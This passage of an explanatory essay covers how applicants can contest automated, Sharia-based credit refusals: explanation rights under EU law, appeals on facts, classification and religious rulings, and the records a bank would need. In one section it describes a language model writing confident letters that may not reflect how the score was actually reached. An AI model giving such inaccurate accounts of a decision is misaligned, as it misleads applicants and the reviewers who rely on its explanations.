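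If a supplier sold a bank a "non-halal" flag that automatically vetoed an application, the supplier would clearly be making an automated decision. This is less clear if the flag only took 50 points off a score that the bank calculated itself. But if no employee considered the application, the bank's own refusal would be an automated decision anyway. If an underwriter looked at the photograph, spoke to Yusuf and was free to overrule the software, these rights might not apply, though Yusuf would also have less need of them. If the underwriter merely clicked "confirm", the refusal would still be automated.

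In February 2025, the court explained what applicants are entitled to know, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused someone a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the person must get a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet that requirement, but explaining how different data would have changed the result could be enough. If a company claims that part of the answer is a trade secret, it has to show that part to the regulator or court, which decides how much the applicant may see.

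For Yusuf, a good explanation might be that the software labelled one photograph "casino", that this lowered his score by 50 points, and that without the deduction he would have passed with 630. He could respond to that quickly. The Austrian case did not involve religion, but the religious ruling that links a photograph to a deduction seems to be one of the principles the bank applied, so he could reasonably ask to see the ruling too.

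Amina would have a stronger right if she lived in Dublin. The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive lets consumers ask for human intervention, a clear explanation and a review whenever a credit check involves automated processing, even if a person made the final decision. It doesn't cover finance for Yusuf's business van. The AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation of decisions based on high-risk systems, but this will probably have little effect on credit scoring until the postponed duties start in December 2027.

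### Three kinds of appeal

An applicant who says "this flag is wrong" could mean three different things, and a bank that sends all three kinds of complaint to the same desk will handle some badly.

| Appeal | What the applicant might argue | Who could decide |
|---|---|---|
| On the facts | "The chips were toys." | A trained employee, an ombudsman or a court |
| On the classification | "I bought a hospice raffle ticket, and your ruling on gambling doesn't cover that." | Sharia compliance staff, or the Sharia board in hard cases |
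| On the religious ruling | "I follow al-Azhar on savings interest." | The Sharia board or the national council |

An appeal on the facts needs no religious knowledge. It depends mainly on who has to prove what. A classical maxim of Islamic law puts the burden of proof on the person who makes a claim and lets the person who denies it swear an oath. The maxim was meant for court cases, but it suits this situation well. Here the bank claims that Yusuf gambled, so a letter from the charity should be more than enough, and perhaps his word should be too.

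In an appeal on the classification, both sides agree on what happened. The raffle buyer admits that she paid £2 and disputes only whether the bank's ruling covers it. Neither an ordinary loan officer nor a language model should guess whether it does. Hard cases could be slow, since Bank Negara Malaysia only requires a bank's Shariah committee to meet once every two months. To avoid making people wait that long for a car, the bank could decide the application without the flag and let the committee settle the question for future cases.

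Appeals against the ruling itself are the hardest to win, and secular courts are unlikely to help. In 2004, borrowers from an Islamic bank in Bahrain told the English Court of Appeal that their contracts were disguised loans at interest and therefore invalid under Sharia. The court applied English law and declined to settle disputed points of religious law. Malaysian courts must refer such questions to the Shariah Advisory Council and accept its answer. A company that had leased ships from an Islamic bank challenged this system as unconstitutional, but in 2019 the Federal Court upheld the system by five votes to four.

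Amina can still turn to the bank's own scholars, who may well have written the ruling she objects to. They are entitled to keep it, because a bank needs one position on interest. But she can also ask them the narrower question of whether they have ever ruled that the bank must refuse a buyer who has earned £18 of interest. If they haven't, she can win without persuading anyone that al-Azhar is right.

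### Why a fluent explanation carries no authority

Suppose a language model like the one in SocialCredit+ writes Yusuf a letter saying that the bank found an indication of maysir, which the Qur'an forbids in verse 5:90. The verse does forbid maysir, but the letter, however well written, doesn't identify anyone with the authority to decide that a bank should penalise him for it.

A ruling has authority in a bank because qualified people made it, the bank or the law appointed them, and they must answer for it. They can also withdraw it. A language model can produce the same sentences without that authority. If the developers replaced the rulings in its knowledge base with the al-Azhar opinion, it would write Amina an equally polished letter explaining why her interest was lawful. Such models also make mistakes about Islamic law, but even a flawless summary would only report a scholar's ruling.

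The letter may not describe how the software reached its result. One component could deduct the points and another could write the letter afterwards from whatever passages the search retrieved. The bank can check by recalculating the score without the photograph. If the score doesn't change, the photograph was not the reason. Employees who review appeals should probably look at the photograph before they read the letter, since a confident explanation could easily sway them.

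### The records a lender would need

These appeals can work only if the bank can reconstruct what happened. International Banker's *To Improve Financial Inclusion, AI-Powered Credit Models Must Be Transparent and Contestable* (2026) describes how a model may reduce twelve months of account activity to a few variables, such as average income and the number of overdrafts. If Amina's file contained only "interest received: yes", nobody could tell whether the entry referred to £18 from a salary account or a refund from a shoe shop.

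Yusuf's file might look like this:

| Record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Religious ruling | Ruling on gambling, version 2, with its date, reasons, approvers and any dissent |
| Ruling that justifies the penalty | None |
| Coded rule | "Flag evidence of casino visits", version 4, with the names of its writer and approver |
| Evidence | The photograph, its date and who posted it |
| Software output | "Casino", 91% confidence, with the model's version number |
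| Effect | Score reduced from 630 to 580, application refused |
| Review | Yusuf's reply, the reviewer's name, the decision and the reasons |

The second row is the most useful, because an employee who had to fill it in before the filter went live would have discovered that the scholars had never approved a penalty. Some of the rest is already standard practice. The IFSB expects banks to document the reasons for each ruling, and banks in Malaysia must include significant dissenting views in the records of committee decisions they submit to the central bank.

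Detailed records have a drawback, because they create a file of people's alleged sins. American lenders generally have to keep application records for 25 months, or 12 for small-business credit, while European law requires companies to delete personal data they no longer need. The Islamic duty to conceal faults is another reason to delete the records. A bank could let only the people handling an appeal see the evidence, delete it when the legal period ends, and remove a flag from the applicant's active profile as soon as a reviewer clears it.

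The rulings and coded rules contain no personal data, so the bank can keep every version indefinitely. If Yusuf wins his appeal, the bank can look up who else it refused under version 4 of the casino rule, as long as it still has their files, and reopen those cases even if the applicants never complained.
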